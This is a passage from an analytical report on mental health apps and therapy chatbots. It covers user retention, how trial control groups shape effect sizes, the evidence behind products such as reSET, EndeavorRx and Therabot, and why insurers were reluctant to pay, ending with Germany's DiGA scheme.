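People quickly abandon other kinds of apps too, so mental illness and bad therapy software don't explain all of the drop-off. *Smartphones in mental health* (Bauer, Glenn et al., 2020) reports that, across apps of every kind, about a quarter of users abandon an app after opening it once, and that in 2016 the average app kept 4% of its users after 90 days. Pokémon Go, one of the most popular phone games ever released, lost 80% of its users within a few months.

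The mental health apps kept 3.3% of their users at day 30, slightly worse than the 4% that apps in general kept at day 90. The two figures come from different sources and years, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a forecaster in 2017 who knew nothing about therapy and looked up only how long people keep apps would have predicted nearly all of the loss.

Bauer and colleagues also note that only about half of patients take their medicines as prescribed. Pear modeled its products on drugs, and a forecaster who did the same would have expected about half the patients to keep using them. A forecaster who treated the products as phone apps would have expected about one in twenty-five to continue, which was much closer to the actual result, at least for the free apps.

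### Why trials keep people whom open access loses

*Is there a trial bias impacting user engagement* (Baumel, Edan and Kane, 2019) compared published reports on self-guided programmes with independent records of public use of the same programmes. Where researchers had recruited participants and assessed them before and after, use was a median of 4.06 times higher than among the public. In three other reports, people had found a programme by themselves, and their use was 0.84, 1.05 and 1.27 times that in the independent records. The software was the same, so the difference came from the recruitment and the assessments.

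MoodGYM's trial participants and public users can be compared closely because they used the same website in the same period and started with similar levels of depression. In the trial, 66.5% filled in the depression questionnaire at least twice, about four times the 15.6% of public users who did. The gap was wider for completing all five modules, which 22.5% of trial participants did, about 45 times the 0.5% of public users.

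Compounding explains how a fourfold gap between trial and real-world figures becomes a 45-fold one. A programme that keeps 74% of its users at each module has 22% left after five modules, while one that keeps 35% has 0.5% left. A trial that doubles the chance that someone does the next module will therefore overstate completion far more for a long programme than for a short one. Dividing a trial's figure by four is better than using it unadjusted, but it may be far too small a correction for a 12-week course.

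Several features of trials reduce dropout. Trials screen people, and the Motivista trial turned away more than half of those it assessed. Enrolling also involves consent forms and conversations with staff, which Eysenbach thought would filter out people who were only half interested, whereas downloading an app takes one tap. Trials also have what Eysenbach called "push factors", such as reminders and research assistants who follow up with participants. HCPLive's *Mental Health Apps Gain High Uptake but Struggle With Adherence, Retention* (2025) reports that in the 79 pooled trials, 71% of the apps sent reminders and 79% of the trials included some human contact, which was associated with lower dropout.

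Some trials also pay participants. *Digital therapeutics for mental health* (Nwosu, Boardman and colleagues, 2022) reviews the trials behind FDA-authorised products. In the reSET trial, participants came to a clinic twice a week, were supervised by therapists and won prizes worth an average of $277 over 12 weeks. Only 12% dropped out. The prizes were part of the treatment, and Pear kept rewards in the commercial product. But $277 is about a sixth of reSET's list price, and most patients prescribed an app do not see a therapist twice a week as a result.

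Use of Akili's EndeavorRx fell as supervision loosened. In a four-week trial with close parental oversight, engagement was 83% by the company's own definition. In a longer study without a control group, children were playing a third fewer game missions at week 4 and half as many at week 12. Trials can also lose many of their participants. When researchers tested Somryst's programme entirely online on 1,149 people with insomnia and mild depressive symptoms, more than half had left by the sixth week.

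### Effort, symptoms, novelty and recovery

Effort is the most obvious explanation, but it does not predict which apps do worst. Each MoodGYM module takes 30 to 45 minutes, and people who give up on such programmes say they forgot, had no time or did not find them useful, according to Smith and colleagues. Yet breathing exercises, which take a few minutes, had the lowest retention of any type, while people spent over 20 minutes a day on meditation apps and were more likely to come back.

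Many clinicians would say users stopped because depression saps motivation and concentration, which is plausible for severe illness, but the evidence from milder cases is against it. Motivista is an extreme case, since people with low motivation must open the app regularly for 16 weeks to treat that symptom. But on MoodGYM, people who went beyond the first module had slightly higher depression scores at the start than people who did not. Baumel and colleagues found no significant difference in day-30 retention between apps for mental health problems, apps for happiness and apps for meditation. Ordinary apps, whose users are mostly well, lose nearly as large a share of their users.

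Fading curiosity fits the timing better. Many people who install a free app are only having a look, and they leave in the first days. If so, better design would help less than developers hope. Kaveladze and colleagues found that apps that experts rated higher in quality had more downloads and revenue, but kept hardly any more of their users after one, seven or 30 days. In the 79 trials, game-like features did not improve retention either, and may have made it worse.

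Generic content may be another reason users stopped, and generative AI might help with that. A recorded breathing exercise is the same on the tenth day as on the first. The apps with better retention had material that kept changing, either because users added to it, as in a mood diary, or because other people replied. In the pooled trials, adherence was 69% for apps that personalised their content and 62% overall, but only a few trials contributed to that comparison. Two early chatbots in Baumel and colleagues' sample, Woebot and Wysa, had usage much like that of the other apps.

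Some people stop because they are better or have learned what they came for, which Smith and colleagues call "e-attainment". This may well explain part of the zero for breathing apps, since people who have learned to breathe slowly no longer need the app. But it can't explain most of the loss, because the steepest fall comes within ten days and few people recover from depression that fast. Nwosu and colleagues cite a study that grouped 54,604 patients on an online CBT programme by their pattern of use. A quarter used it heavily and then stopped quickly, as people who had got what they needed might do. More than a third hardly used it at all, and that group improved least.

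### How often people return to general assistants

On almost every measure, people return to general assistants far more than to mental health apps. The figures come mostly from investors and data firms, and their denominators vary as much as those for apps. *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, used estimates from the data company YipitData. On an average day, 36% of ChatGPT's monthly users opened it, and half of its desktop users still used it in the twelfth month. The figures for Google's Gemini were 21% and 25%.

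The 36% is not comparable with the 4.0% open rate of mental health apps. The open rate is a share of everyone who has the app installed, including people who haven't opened it in months, while the 36% is a share of people who used ChatGPT that month. If only a quarter of the people with a mental health app installed open it in a given month, its 4.0% would become 16% on ChatGPT's measure, still less than half of ChatGPT's rate.

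BOND, another investment firm, also used data from YipitData. It reported that by May 2025, 80% of people who used ChatGPT in one week used it again the next, up from 58% about two years before. If people who skipped a week never returned, almost nobody would be left after a year at that rate, so either many do return or most of the losses are among new users. The data firm Apptopia (2026) reported that Claude was losing 46% of its users within 30 days, down from 55% six months earlier. Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention* found that 74% of paying ChatGPT customers were still paying after three quarters, while most other AI tools kept 20% to 40%.

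| Product | Measure | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median mental health app (Baumel and colleagues) | Opened on day 30 | 3.3% | People who installed and opened it |
| PTSD Coach (Fleming and colleagues) | Still using after a year | 10.6% | People who installed it |
| ChatGPT (Moore and Moore) | Still using in month 12 | 50% | Desktop users |
| ChatGPT (BOND) | Used again the next week | 80% | Last week's desktop users |
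| Claude (Apptopia) | Kept for 30 days | 54% | All app users |
| ChatGPT (Earnest Analytics) | Still paying after three quarters | 74% | Paying customers |
| Sora (Moore and Moore) | Still using on day 30 | under 8% | New users |

The one-year comparison is the least open to dispute. ChatGPT's retention over a year is 50%, almost five times PTSD Coach's 10.6%. Desktop users may be keener than people who only have the app on a phone, and many of them use ChatGPT for work, but neither difference seems likely to explain such a large gap.

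Generative AI does not guarantee that users stay. OpenAI's video app Sora reached 12 million downloads but kept fewer than 8% of its users to day 30, whereas the top consumer apps keep more than 30%, even though Sora was far more novel than any therapy app and had far more computing power behind it. Tunguz, a venture investor, puts five-month retention for individual AI models between the high single digits and about 40%, which is between that of a mobile game and a social network. These figures overstate how many people stop using AI, because those who leave one model often move to a newer one.

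Two other popular figures are poor measures of retention. According to Fortune (2026), Claude's daily users spent an average of 34.7 minutes on it in January 2026, the most of any assistant. The two peer-support apps of 2018 reached 35 minutes on the same measure but still lost nine in ten users within a month. The measure can stay high as users leave because it excludes anyone who didn't open the app that day. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reported that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. But its sample excluded anyone who sent no messages in the first 28 days, who would have lowered the average, and OpenAI gave no retention rate with the figure.

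### How much of that use is about health or feelings

A person who asks ChatGPT about anxiety once, and afterwards uses it only for spreadsheets, counts as a retained user. None of the figures for general assistants measures how many people who started using one for their mental health were still doing so a month later, which would be comparable to the 3.3%. The closest substitute is the share of conversations that are personal.

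*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) analysed 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Over three years, "expressive" conversations grew to at least a fifth of use. The label covers any chat in which someone attaches a personal disclosure to a concrete request, from a student who mentions being nervous while asking for help with an application to someone in serious distress. Donors may also hold back their most private chats. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that self-expression was much more visible in 2025 than before, and that conversations about health, relationships and personal reflection were longer than those about tasks such as translation.

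In the logs used for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), users mostly treated ChatGPT as an adviser or an assistant. Companionship was always the least common role but grew over time, and only 13.7% of it took place outside the voice interface.

All this suggests that people get emotional support as a by-product of a tool they already open for other reasons. Most mental health apps failed because people had to remember to open a separate app, and these users don't have to. But this evidence doesn't show that anyone goes through anything like a course of treatment.

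### Purpose-built generative chatbots

The evidence on mental health chatbots is thinner, and little of it measures retention in open use. The best test of whether generative replies keep people coming back is a small trial. *GenAI-DBT* (2026) randomly assigned people to practise mindfulness skills for 30 days with a web programme, a chatbot or a generative AI platform drawing on dialectical behaviour therapy, a relative of CBT. Participants met the target of four practice sessions a week in 71% of weeks with the generative platform, 53% with the web programme and 42% with the chatbot.

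Generative AI's apparent advantage is uncertain because each group had only 13 to 15 people and the analysis covered only those who had followed the study's protocol. Seven people, half of the generative group, met the target in all four weeks, compared with six in the web group. The generative group was active on 14.4 days on average and the web group on 12.6, a difference that chance alone would often produce. However, conversations were longer on the generative platform, with a median of seven user messages, compared with three with the chatbot.

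The web group's figure is more useful to a forecaster because people using the plainest version were active on 42% of days, about ten times the 4.0% open rate of ordinary apps. In these data, being in a trial made a much bigger difference than having generative AI.

Slingshot AI, which makes a generative chatbot called Ash, has studied people for longer. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety for up to a year, with no control group. People who used the chatbot more did better, perhaps because using it helps, or perhaps because people who are improving find it easier to keep going. A later study of Ash in ordinary use, *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), also had no control group. A retention curve can't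 show whether people dropped off because they were doing especially badly or because they felt well enough to stop, both of which the paper acknowledges are possible.

### Benefit or dependence

A high return rate is good for a company that sells subscriptions, but it doesn't show whether a treatment is working. If a patient still needed Somryst's nine-week course after a year, the treatment would have failed. Someone who meditates with an app for ten years may be getting exactly what they wanted, since meditation is meant to last. Someone who returns to a companion chatbot every night may be less lonely as a result, or may be seeing fewer people.

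A product's design can encourage longer use or help people manage away from the screen. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* warns that a system that encourages long engagement may create risks for people seeking advice on health, relationships or major decisions. The Ash study argues that a purpose-built model can aim to help people manage away from the screen, whereas general assistants commonly aim for engagement. That goal is reasonable, but it is also a selling point for purpose-built products, and the study can't show that Ash achieves it because it had no control group.

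Researchers need to know at least what people use a product for, because counting visits and asking users whether they like it won't settle the matter. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, asked users how long they had been using it and sorted their conversations by purpose. Its examples range from practising English with a language coach to discussing work and relationship troubles with a chatbot friend, and a retention table would not distinguish ten hours of one from ten hours of the other.

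Eysenbach's 2005 paper proposed a "run-in and withdrawal" trial for products that lose most users early but keep a loyal core. Everyone starts with the product, and once the early leavers have gone, the researchers randomly take it away from some of the remaining users. If those users do no worse without it, using it was not helping them much. If they get worse and stay worse, it probably was helping. If they are miserable for two weeks and then recover, that looks more like dependence.

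## Whether the products worked in trials and in ordinary use

Most trials of digital therapeutics were simpler than the withdrawal design Eysenbach proposed. Researchers randomly gave some people the product and others something else, or nothing, and compared the two groups after a few weeks. On average the products helped a little. The size of the benefit depended heavily on what the control group received, so a forecaster who copies an effect size without checking what that was can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

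### What the control group gets

People in a trial improve for many reasons besides the treatment. They often enrol when they feel worst, so many would feel better a month later anyway. They expect to improve, and they get some attention from researchers. A good control group goes through all of this too, so that only the treatment differs.

People on a waiting list get nothing until the trial ends. They can still recover naturally, but they have no new activity and little reason to expect improvement, and waiting may make them worse. In the trial reported in *A dialectical behavior therapy skills training smartphone app for recurrent binge eating*, the average number of binges among people on the waiting list rose from 14 to 18 in six weeks, which widened the gap in the app's favour. Norwegian researchers planning a trial of two popular apps rejected a waiting list partly for this reason.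 Their protocol, *Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of the Tankevirus and Grubl Mental Health Apps*, adds that participants would see no plausible reason to wait for a download.

In a usual-care control group, people continue whatever treatment they already had, which may be regular therapy or almost nothing. A sham app, or digital placebo, resembles the product and takes up similar time but lacks the part meant to treat the condition. Shams are the hardest control to build and the least common. Bos, Preller and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges With the Use of Digital Sham*, found them in 68 of 313 studies.

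People given sham apps improve a good deal. Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues (2026) pooled 30 trials in *Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms* and found that depression scores in the sham groups improved by 0.44 standard deviations, and by 0.69 among people with a psychiatric diagnosis. Some of that improvement is natural recovery, but the trials had no untreated group to show how much.

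The Motivista trial shows how much the choice of comparison group matters. Its effect size was only 0.36 because patients with the control app improved too. Compared with a group that had not changed at all, the same 6.8-point improvement would have given an effect size of about 0.94, which most researchers would call large. Untreated patients usually improve somewhat, so a waiting-list group would have given an effect size between these two figures.

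### Pooled results by type of control

*Digital health interventions for mental health disorders* (Crocamo, Palpella and colleagues, 2025) collected the meta-analyses for each diagnosis, which combine the results of many trials into one average. Most covered guided internet programmes rather than stand-alone apps, so their results probably overstate how well apps work. The table shows these results alongside those for mindfulness apps from *Mobile apps to reduce depressive symptoms and alcohol use in youth*. Positive numbers favour the digital product.

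| Product and symptoms | Against a waiting list or no treatment | Against an active comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Internet programmes, depression | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Internet programmes, social anxiety | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Internet programmes, panic | 1.08 | 0.02 |
| Computer programmes, phobias | 1.11 | −0.30 |
| Mindfulness apps for young people, depression | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Mindfulness apps for young people, anxiety | 0.35 | not significant |

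The 0.59 figure for depression combines comparisons with waiting lists and with other controls, since 12 of its 22 trials used placebo or usual care. Crocamo and colleagues rated the certainty of nearly all these results as low or very low.

In the right-hand column, "active" can mean an established treatment or just another activity. Matching the comparison is therefore a success if it was an established treatment for panic and a failure if it was a sham app. Crocamo and colleagues describe internet programmes as effective "compared with active interventions" for panic disorder, but their estimate is 0.02, so the programmes did about as well as the alternatives.

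The largest meta-analysis of apps alone, *Current evidence on the efficacy of mental health smartphone apps* (Linardon, Torous and colleagues, 2024), pooled 176 trials and reported effect sizes of 0.28 for depression and 0.26 for anxiety. The depression result means that one extra person benefits for every 11.5 who get an app, according to The Mental Elf's *Apps for depression and anxiety*. About 60% of the trials used inactive controls and 23% used placebo apps, according to Simply Psychology's *Efficacy of Mental Health Smartphone Apps for Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety*. Effects were larger against inactive controls, so the effect on depression compared with a placebo app is probably below 0.28.

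Some other reviews report larger effects. *Efficacy of mobile applications in treating depression*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found an effect size of 0.46, but from only 17 trials with very uneven results. Small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished, which raises the average of the published ones. *Standalone mental health apps improve symptoms* (Kulke, Fuhrmann and colleagues, 2025) checked for this bias in 72 trials comparing stand-alone apps with inactive controls. Correcting for it reduced the effects on depression and anxiety to small ones, but the effect on sleep held up.

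A forecaster could reasonably start with an effect size of 0.2 to 0.3 for a depression app compared with a credible alternative. Users of sham apps, which lack the therapy content, improved by 0.44 during trials. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is a difference between groups and the second is a change over time, but they suggest that most of the improvement a user notices would have happened without the therapy content.

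### When participants drop out

Researchers also have to decide how to treat people who stop using the product. Analysing only those who finished biases the comparison, because finishers differ from quitters in ways that affect recovery. Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by keeping everyone in their randomly assigned group, whether or not they ever opened the app.

Suppose 100 people get an app and 100 do not. Forty follow the programme and improve by 6 points on a depression scale. The other 60 give up and improve by 2 points, as does the control group. Comparing only the finishers with the control group gives a benefit of 4 points. An intention-to-treat analysis, which counts all 100 people given the app, gives 1.6. The lower figure better predicts the average benefit when a clinic offers the app to patients. The higher one may overstate the benefit even for the 40 finishers, because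 people who complete a course might have improved by more than 2 points without it.

Intention-to-treat analysis requires researchers to estimate how the dropouts fared. They used to assume that each dropout's score stayed at its last recorded value. Many now use statistical models that estimate the missing scores from people with similar records. Neither method works well when most of the data are missing, as they were in the online trial of Somryst's programme.

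Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses*, found that across 169 trials, 28.0% of people in the app groups dropped out, compared with 23.7% in the control groups. If the extra dropouts left because the app did nothing for them, results from the remaining users would overstate its benefit. Kraiss and colleagues judged that only 47% of the trials had a low risk of bias from dropout, and that 67% had followed intention-to-treat principles.

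Companies often point out that people who use a product more improve more. In one Somryst trial, people who completed all six modules had a larger fall in insomnia than those who did not. Nwosu and colleagues report that in the online trial, people who completed fewer than four modules did no better overall than the control group. As with Ash, people who are recovering may find it easier to keep going, so the pattern can't show how much the sixth module helps.

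Even an intention-to-treat result overstates the benefit in ordinary use, because many more people quit outside trials than in them. In the pooled trials described earlier, 62% of participants completed the minimum use. If only they benefited, the average effect of 0.28 across all participants implies an effect of about 0.45 among those who completed it. Use was a median of about four times higher in trials than among the public, so perhaps 15% of ordinary users would reach the minimum, and the average effect across everyone who starts would be about 0.07. This is a rough calculation that combines different sets of trials, but it suggests that the average benefit across a whole population is almost too small to measure.

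Many of the apps people can download have not been tested in a trial. Orygen's *New research reveals disconnect between the science of mental health apps* (2026) reports that only 52% of the apps tested in clinical trials were available to the public, and that more effective apps were no more likely to be available than others.

### reSET, EndeavorRx and the schizophrenia app

The best-known products had better trials than most apps, but each trial answered a narrower question than the marketing suggested.

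*Internet-delivered treatment for substance abuse* (Campbell, Nunes and colleagues, 2014) tested the programme that became reSET on 507 people at outpatient addiction clinics. Half had usual care. The other half used the software in place of about two hours of counselling a week and could win prizes for abstinence and completing modules. The FDA's review left out patients whose main problem was opioids. Among the rest, about 40% of the reSET group were abstinent in the last four weeks of treatment, versus about 18% with usual care.

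The difference was large, but the control patients could not win prizes. The trial therefore tested software and rewards together, and rewarding abstinence works without software. Nwosu and colleagues note that reSET's advantage disappeared during follow-up, once the prizes had stopped. The prizes are therefore the more likely cause, although many addiction treatments lose their effect after they end.

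The trial behind reSET-O, for opioid addiction, better isolated the effect of the software's lessons. All 170 patients received the medicine buprenorphine and rewards for abstinence, and only one group also had the software. That group was abstinent for about ten more days out of 84 than the other group. Its patients did every session in the clinic with a therapist supervising, so the trial is weak evidence of how well the app works for someone using it alone at home.

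Akili's main trial had a better control than most. It randomly assigned 348 children with ADHD to play either EndeavorRx or another video game that exercised mental abilities not central to ADHD. Both groups were assigned to play for 25 minutes a day, five days a week, for four weeks. Only 6% of the EndeavorRx group dropped out, so missing data are a minor concern.

The children who played EndeavorRx improved by 0.93 points on a computer test of attention called the TOVA, while the others improved by 0.03, an effect size of just under 0.3. But parents in both groups reported similar improvements in their children's symptoms. The FDA authorised the game based on the attention test, and its official description included a warning that children might show no benefit in typical behavioural symptoms such as hyperactivity.

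Two explanations are plausible for the gap between the children's test scores and their parents' ratings. Playing an attention game may make children better at a computer attention test, which is a similar task, without changing how they behave at home or in class. Or the game may have helped a little, but the parents' ratings were too imprecise to show a small benefit, particularly as every parent had seen their child make an effort for a month. More precise ratings from a larger trial could help settle the question. In the meantime, a forecast of demand should use the parents' ratings, because families decide whether to renew a prescription by what they see at home.

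Pear's schizophrenia app had the most demanding control of all, a sham app. Bos and colleagues note that the sham showed patients a timer where the real app offered coping strategies. In a trial of 112 people, the real app did no better than the sham. If Pear had compared it with a waiting list instead, it might well have reported a success.

The result is weaker evidence against the app than it looks. With 56 people in each group, a trial has only about an even chance of detecting a true effect of 0.36, the size Click found for Motivista in a trial with four times as many patients. The app may have had no effect, or one too small for this trial to detect. This is also a reason to distrust small trials with positive results, since they tend to reach significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect.

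### The claim that reSET-O saved money

In March 2022 Pear Therapeutics also publicised evidence from ordinary use. It compared 64 patients who used an 84-day prescription of reSET-O with patients who did not engage with it. Over nine months the users cost $2,708 less in hospital and clinician services, mainly because they had 46% fewer hospital stays.

These patients decided for themselves whether to use the app. Someone with an opioid addiction who completes lessons on a phone for 12 weeks probably has a working phone, somewhere to live and some determination to recover, all of which help keep people out of hospital.

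Suppose, for example, that the app has no effect at all and doctors prescribe it to 128 patients. Half are fairly settled, and over nine months they cost an average of $1,800 each and have 10 hospital stays per 100 patients. The other half are in crisis, with four times the costs and hospital stays. Three-quarters of the settled patients use the app, but only a quarter of the patients in crisis do.

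| | Settled | In crisis | Average cost | Hospital stays per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the app | 48 | 16 | $3,150 | 17.5 |
| Did not use it | 16 | 48 | $5,850 | 32.5 |

In this invented example, the app does nothing, yet its users cost $2,700 less and have 46% fewer hospital stays, almost exactly what Pear reported. Because the numbers were chosen to match Pear's result, the example can't establish that motivation explains all of it. It does show that researchers can't use this comparison to tell a useful app from a useless one unless they account for how the groups differed at the start.

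Pear could have learned more by comparing everyone who received a prescription with similar patients who were never offered one, as in an intention-to-treat analysis. In the example, the 128 patients cost $4,500 each on average whether or not the clinic prescribes the app. Pear could also have compared each group's costs in the nine months before the prescription as a check.

The savings estimate would still have two other problems. Hospital bills vary widely, and a single $100,000 stay raises the average for a group of 64 by about $1,560. Pear also described the savings as coming from hospital and clinician services. If the figure leaves out the cost of the app, the $1,665 list price would offset three-fifths of the savings.

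### Independent reviews of clinical gain and cost

In March 2024, the Peterson Health Technology Institute, an American nonprofit that assesses digital health products, published a review of digital diabetes tools from eight companies, including DarioHealth. People who used the tools lowered their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months, by 0.23 to 0.60 percentage points more than people with usual care. Doctors commonly treat about half a percentage point as the smallest change that matters, so most of the gains were too small to matter much. The tools also raised total spending, because their fees exceeded the savings from avoided care.

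The institute was more positive about programmes for back and joint pain later that year. Remote programmes led by physical therapists, the business Sword is in, relieved pain about as well as clinic visits and could lower spending by replacing an expensive service. Most of the diabetes tools, by contrast, were an extra cost on top of the doctor's visits and medicines patients still needed.

A forecast of savings from AI should identify which existing cost will disappear. An app that improves health slightly but doesn't replace an existing expense will usually increase total spending, even if its trial results are sound.

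### The trials of generative chatbots

The 2025 trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot built at Dartmouth College, attracted the most attention. Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use it for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Depression scores fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group, with effect sizes between 0.85 and 0.90.

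Therabot's effect was larger than most apps achieve against a waiting list, and larger than the 0.59 for internet programmes for depression. But the effect for those programmes fell by about half against active comparisons. If Therabot's fell by the same proportion, it would be a little over 0.4, still a good result for software. Only a trial against a credible alternative could show how much it would fall, and Therabot's trial did not include one.

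Some accounts also credit generative AI with results from older software. *The Digital Mirror* describes Woebot and Wysa as among the first generative therapy systems, although Woebot relied mainly on scripts. In Woebot's first trial, students who used it for two weeks had less depression than students given only information (an effect size of about 0.44), but the groups did not differ in anxiety, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a November 2026 meta-analysis of ten trials, found almost the same effect on depression (0.40) and no measurable effect on anxiety.

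Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) made a more demanding comparison in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They assigned 147 adults to ChatMind (a generative therapy app), ChatGPT or no treatment for three weeks. The ChatGPT group was told only to talk to it as if it were a therapist. On the main depression questionnaire, the two chatbots had nearly the same effect compared with no treatment, 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither did better than no treatment on a second depression scale, on anxiety or on well-being.

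The pilot trial, with groups of 44 and 60 people, was too small to rule out a difference between the chatbots of up to roughly 0.4 in either direction. Some participants came through another app from ChatMind's parent company, which would if anything favour ChatMind. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, but the researchers tracked ChatMind use through the app, while ChatGPT users confirmed their own sessions. The ChatMind group also lost more people, so Kuta and colleagues used intention-to-treat for their main analysis.

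For a company that sells a therapy chatbot, the most important comparison is probably with ChatGPT, because a customer who can get similar relief from an assistant they already have gains little from a separate subscription. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* (2026) describes another awkward comparison, in which libraries of ordinary online self-help content did nearly as well as purpose-built programmes, with a difference of less than 0.15.

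### Whether generative chatbots beat scripted ones

Researchers have not yet shown that generative chatbots reduce symptoms more than scripted ones do. Woebot's own staff made the most direct comparison in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025). They randomly assigned 160 adults to use a generative or a scripted version of the app for two weeks in 2023. They did not measure symptoms or design the trial to detect differences between the versions.

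The measured results were mostly similar for the generative and scripted versions. The generative version correctly interpreted a user's problem 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the scripted version. But satisfaction was 23.5 out of 32 for the generative version and 24.0 for the scripted one, and users rated their bond with each at 3.9 out of 5. People with the generative version used it on slightly more days, but they had fewer sessions and exchanged fewer messages.

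Participants may not have noticed the difference between the generative and scripted versions. In the generative group 66% guessed correctly which version they had, compared with 34% in the scripted group. If the only possible answers were "generative" and "scripted", about two-thirds of each group thought they were talking to generative AI. Strict limits on what the model could write may have made the versions harder to tell apart, since Woebot checked every message from the user and the model and kept users to a few set exercises.

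The pooled evidence doesn't show that generative chatbots work better than older kinds. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a 2025 meta-analysis of trials in adolescents and young adults, found that chatbots reduced depression, with an overall effect size of 0.43. Chatbots that choose from prepared replies had the most reliable effect, and those that follow fixed rules had a smaller but significant one. The effect of generative chatbots may be large, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. This is because there were few trials, and it doesn't show that generative chatbots don't work.

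| Product | Compared with | People | Effect size for depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted Woebot, first trial | Information only | Not given here | 0.44 |
| Therabot (generative) | Waiting list | 210 | 0.85–0.90 |
| ChatMind (generative) | No treatment | 147 in whole trial | 0.47 |
| ChatMind (generative) | ChatGPT | 147 in whole trial | 0.03 |
| Generative Woebot | Scripted Woebot | 160 | Not measured |

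The models in these trials are also out of date. Woebot used a model from 2022, and the ChatGPT group mostly used GPT-4o, which is far behind the assistants available in late 2026. Newer models may well hold better conversations, but a more capable model may not produce a proportionate gain in health. Woebot's generative version already interpreted what people wrote much better than the scripted version did, yet its users were no more satisfied.

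Better models also make the control group harder to define. Kuta and colleagues told their untreated participants not to use any chatbot for psychological help during the study. That made the comparison clear, but more than a billion people now use AI, and many patients on a real waiting list will already be talking to a chatbot. As that becomes more common, a new therapy chatbot will improve less on what patients would have done anyway, even if it works as well as it did in its trial.

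## Who pays

Before paying for a product, an insurer asks what it would add to the care its members already get. The FDA decides only whether the product is safe and does what its maker claims. An insurer can agree with the FDA and still decline to pay, because it already covers counselling that may do as much or because the benefit looks too small for the price. Tai and colleagues report that Medicare could take several years to cover even products that the FDA had designated as breakthroughs.

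Medicare can pay only for the kinds of care that Congress has listed, such as doctors' services and medical equipment, and an app that a patient uses alone did not clearly belong to any of them. McCann, Pear's chief executive, wanted a federal benefit category for prescription apps. Without one, companies had to fit their products into payment routes meant for other products and services.

### Routes to payment

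Most makers wanted coverage under the pharmacy benefit because they hoped to charge drug prices. They had to win over the benefit managers, who decide which drugs go on an insurer's list and bargain separately for rebates. Tai and colleagues describe benefit managers as slow to support digital therapeutics. Pear signed up one, Prime Therapeutics, but patients were covered only if their own insurer or employer accepted the product. Benefit managers probably had little reason to hurry for an app with 14,000 prescriptions a year, since the rebates would be tiny. Big Health got onto a separate list of digital health products run by Evernorth, a subsidiary of the insurer Cigna.

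Companies could also bill for an app as a medical device. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, created one billing code for a course of any FDA-cleared prescription behavioural therapy app. A code lets a company send a bill but doesn't oblige anyone to pay it, and CMS did not commit Medicare to paying. Because all such apps shared the code, a price that suited a cheap product would also apply to one listed at $1,665.

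Insurers were more willing to pay for an app as part of a clinician's service, such as remote monitoring. PursueCare uses Pear's old apps in roughly this way. Insurers pay less for these services than for drugs, and staff have to review each patient's data and talk to the patient, so the maker loses the high margins that drew investors to software.

Selling directly to consumers brings in money soonest, but few people will pay hundreds of dollars for something that looks like a free app. Pear's $899 insomnia programme and Akili's game both had this problem. Employers were better customers, and DarioHealth and Big Health sold to them.

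Pear's main source of revenue was its access agreements with state Medicaid programmes, which were a variation on the employer contract. One agreement with a state replaced thousands of separate decisions about individual patients.

### The dispute over Pear

When Pear went bankrupt, McCann wrote that insurers could refuse to pay for treatments that were "clinically necessary, effective, and cost-saving". Payers wanted more evidence than Pear had. According to Tai and colleagues, they held this new type of product to a higher standard than usual, asking for studies comparing the apps with other mental health care and for analyses of return on investment.

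Payers had good reason to question the products' effectiveness. reSET's advantage disappeared after the programme ended, and its trial could not separate the effect of the software from that of the prizes. The evidence that reSET-O saved money was weaker still, since it came from 64 patients who had chosen to use the app. If insurers had believed that it saved $2,708 within nine months, they would have had a strong financial reason to buy it, because that is about $1,000 more than the list price.

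McCann's complaint is more convincing about payers' inconsistency. In early 2022 payers paid for half of the activated prescriptions, although the clinical evidence was the same for all of them. Some refusals must therefore have reflected differences between payers, such as their budgets, their paperwork or whether they had reviewed the product yet.

Insurers' refusal to pay explains only part of Pear's failure, however. If they had paid for every prescription that patients activated in the first quarter of 2022, at the average price Pear was getting, its revenue would have been about $7 million that quarter, or $28 million a year, against annual operating costs of about $136 million. Even if insurers paid for every activated prescription, Pear needed doctors to write roughly 176,000 prescriptions a year to break even at that price, about what it had forecast for 2023. Reliable coverage would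 probably have encouraged more doctors to prescribe, but they would have had to write nearly five times as many prescriptions.

### What happened in Germany, where insurers had to pay

Germany has tried something close to what McCann wanted. Since 2020, doctors there have been able to prescribe listed apps called DiGA (*digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen*, or digital health applications). The federal institute for drugs and medical devices, BfArM, reviews each app, and statutory insurers must pay for every patient who activates a listed one. Lower-risk apps can be listed provisionally without proof of benefit, but their makers must provide it within 12 months, or 24 at most. Makers set their own price for the first year and negotiate it with the insurers after that.

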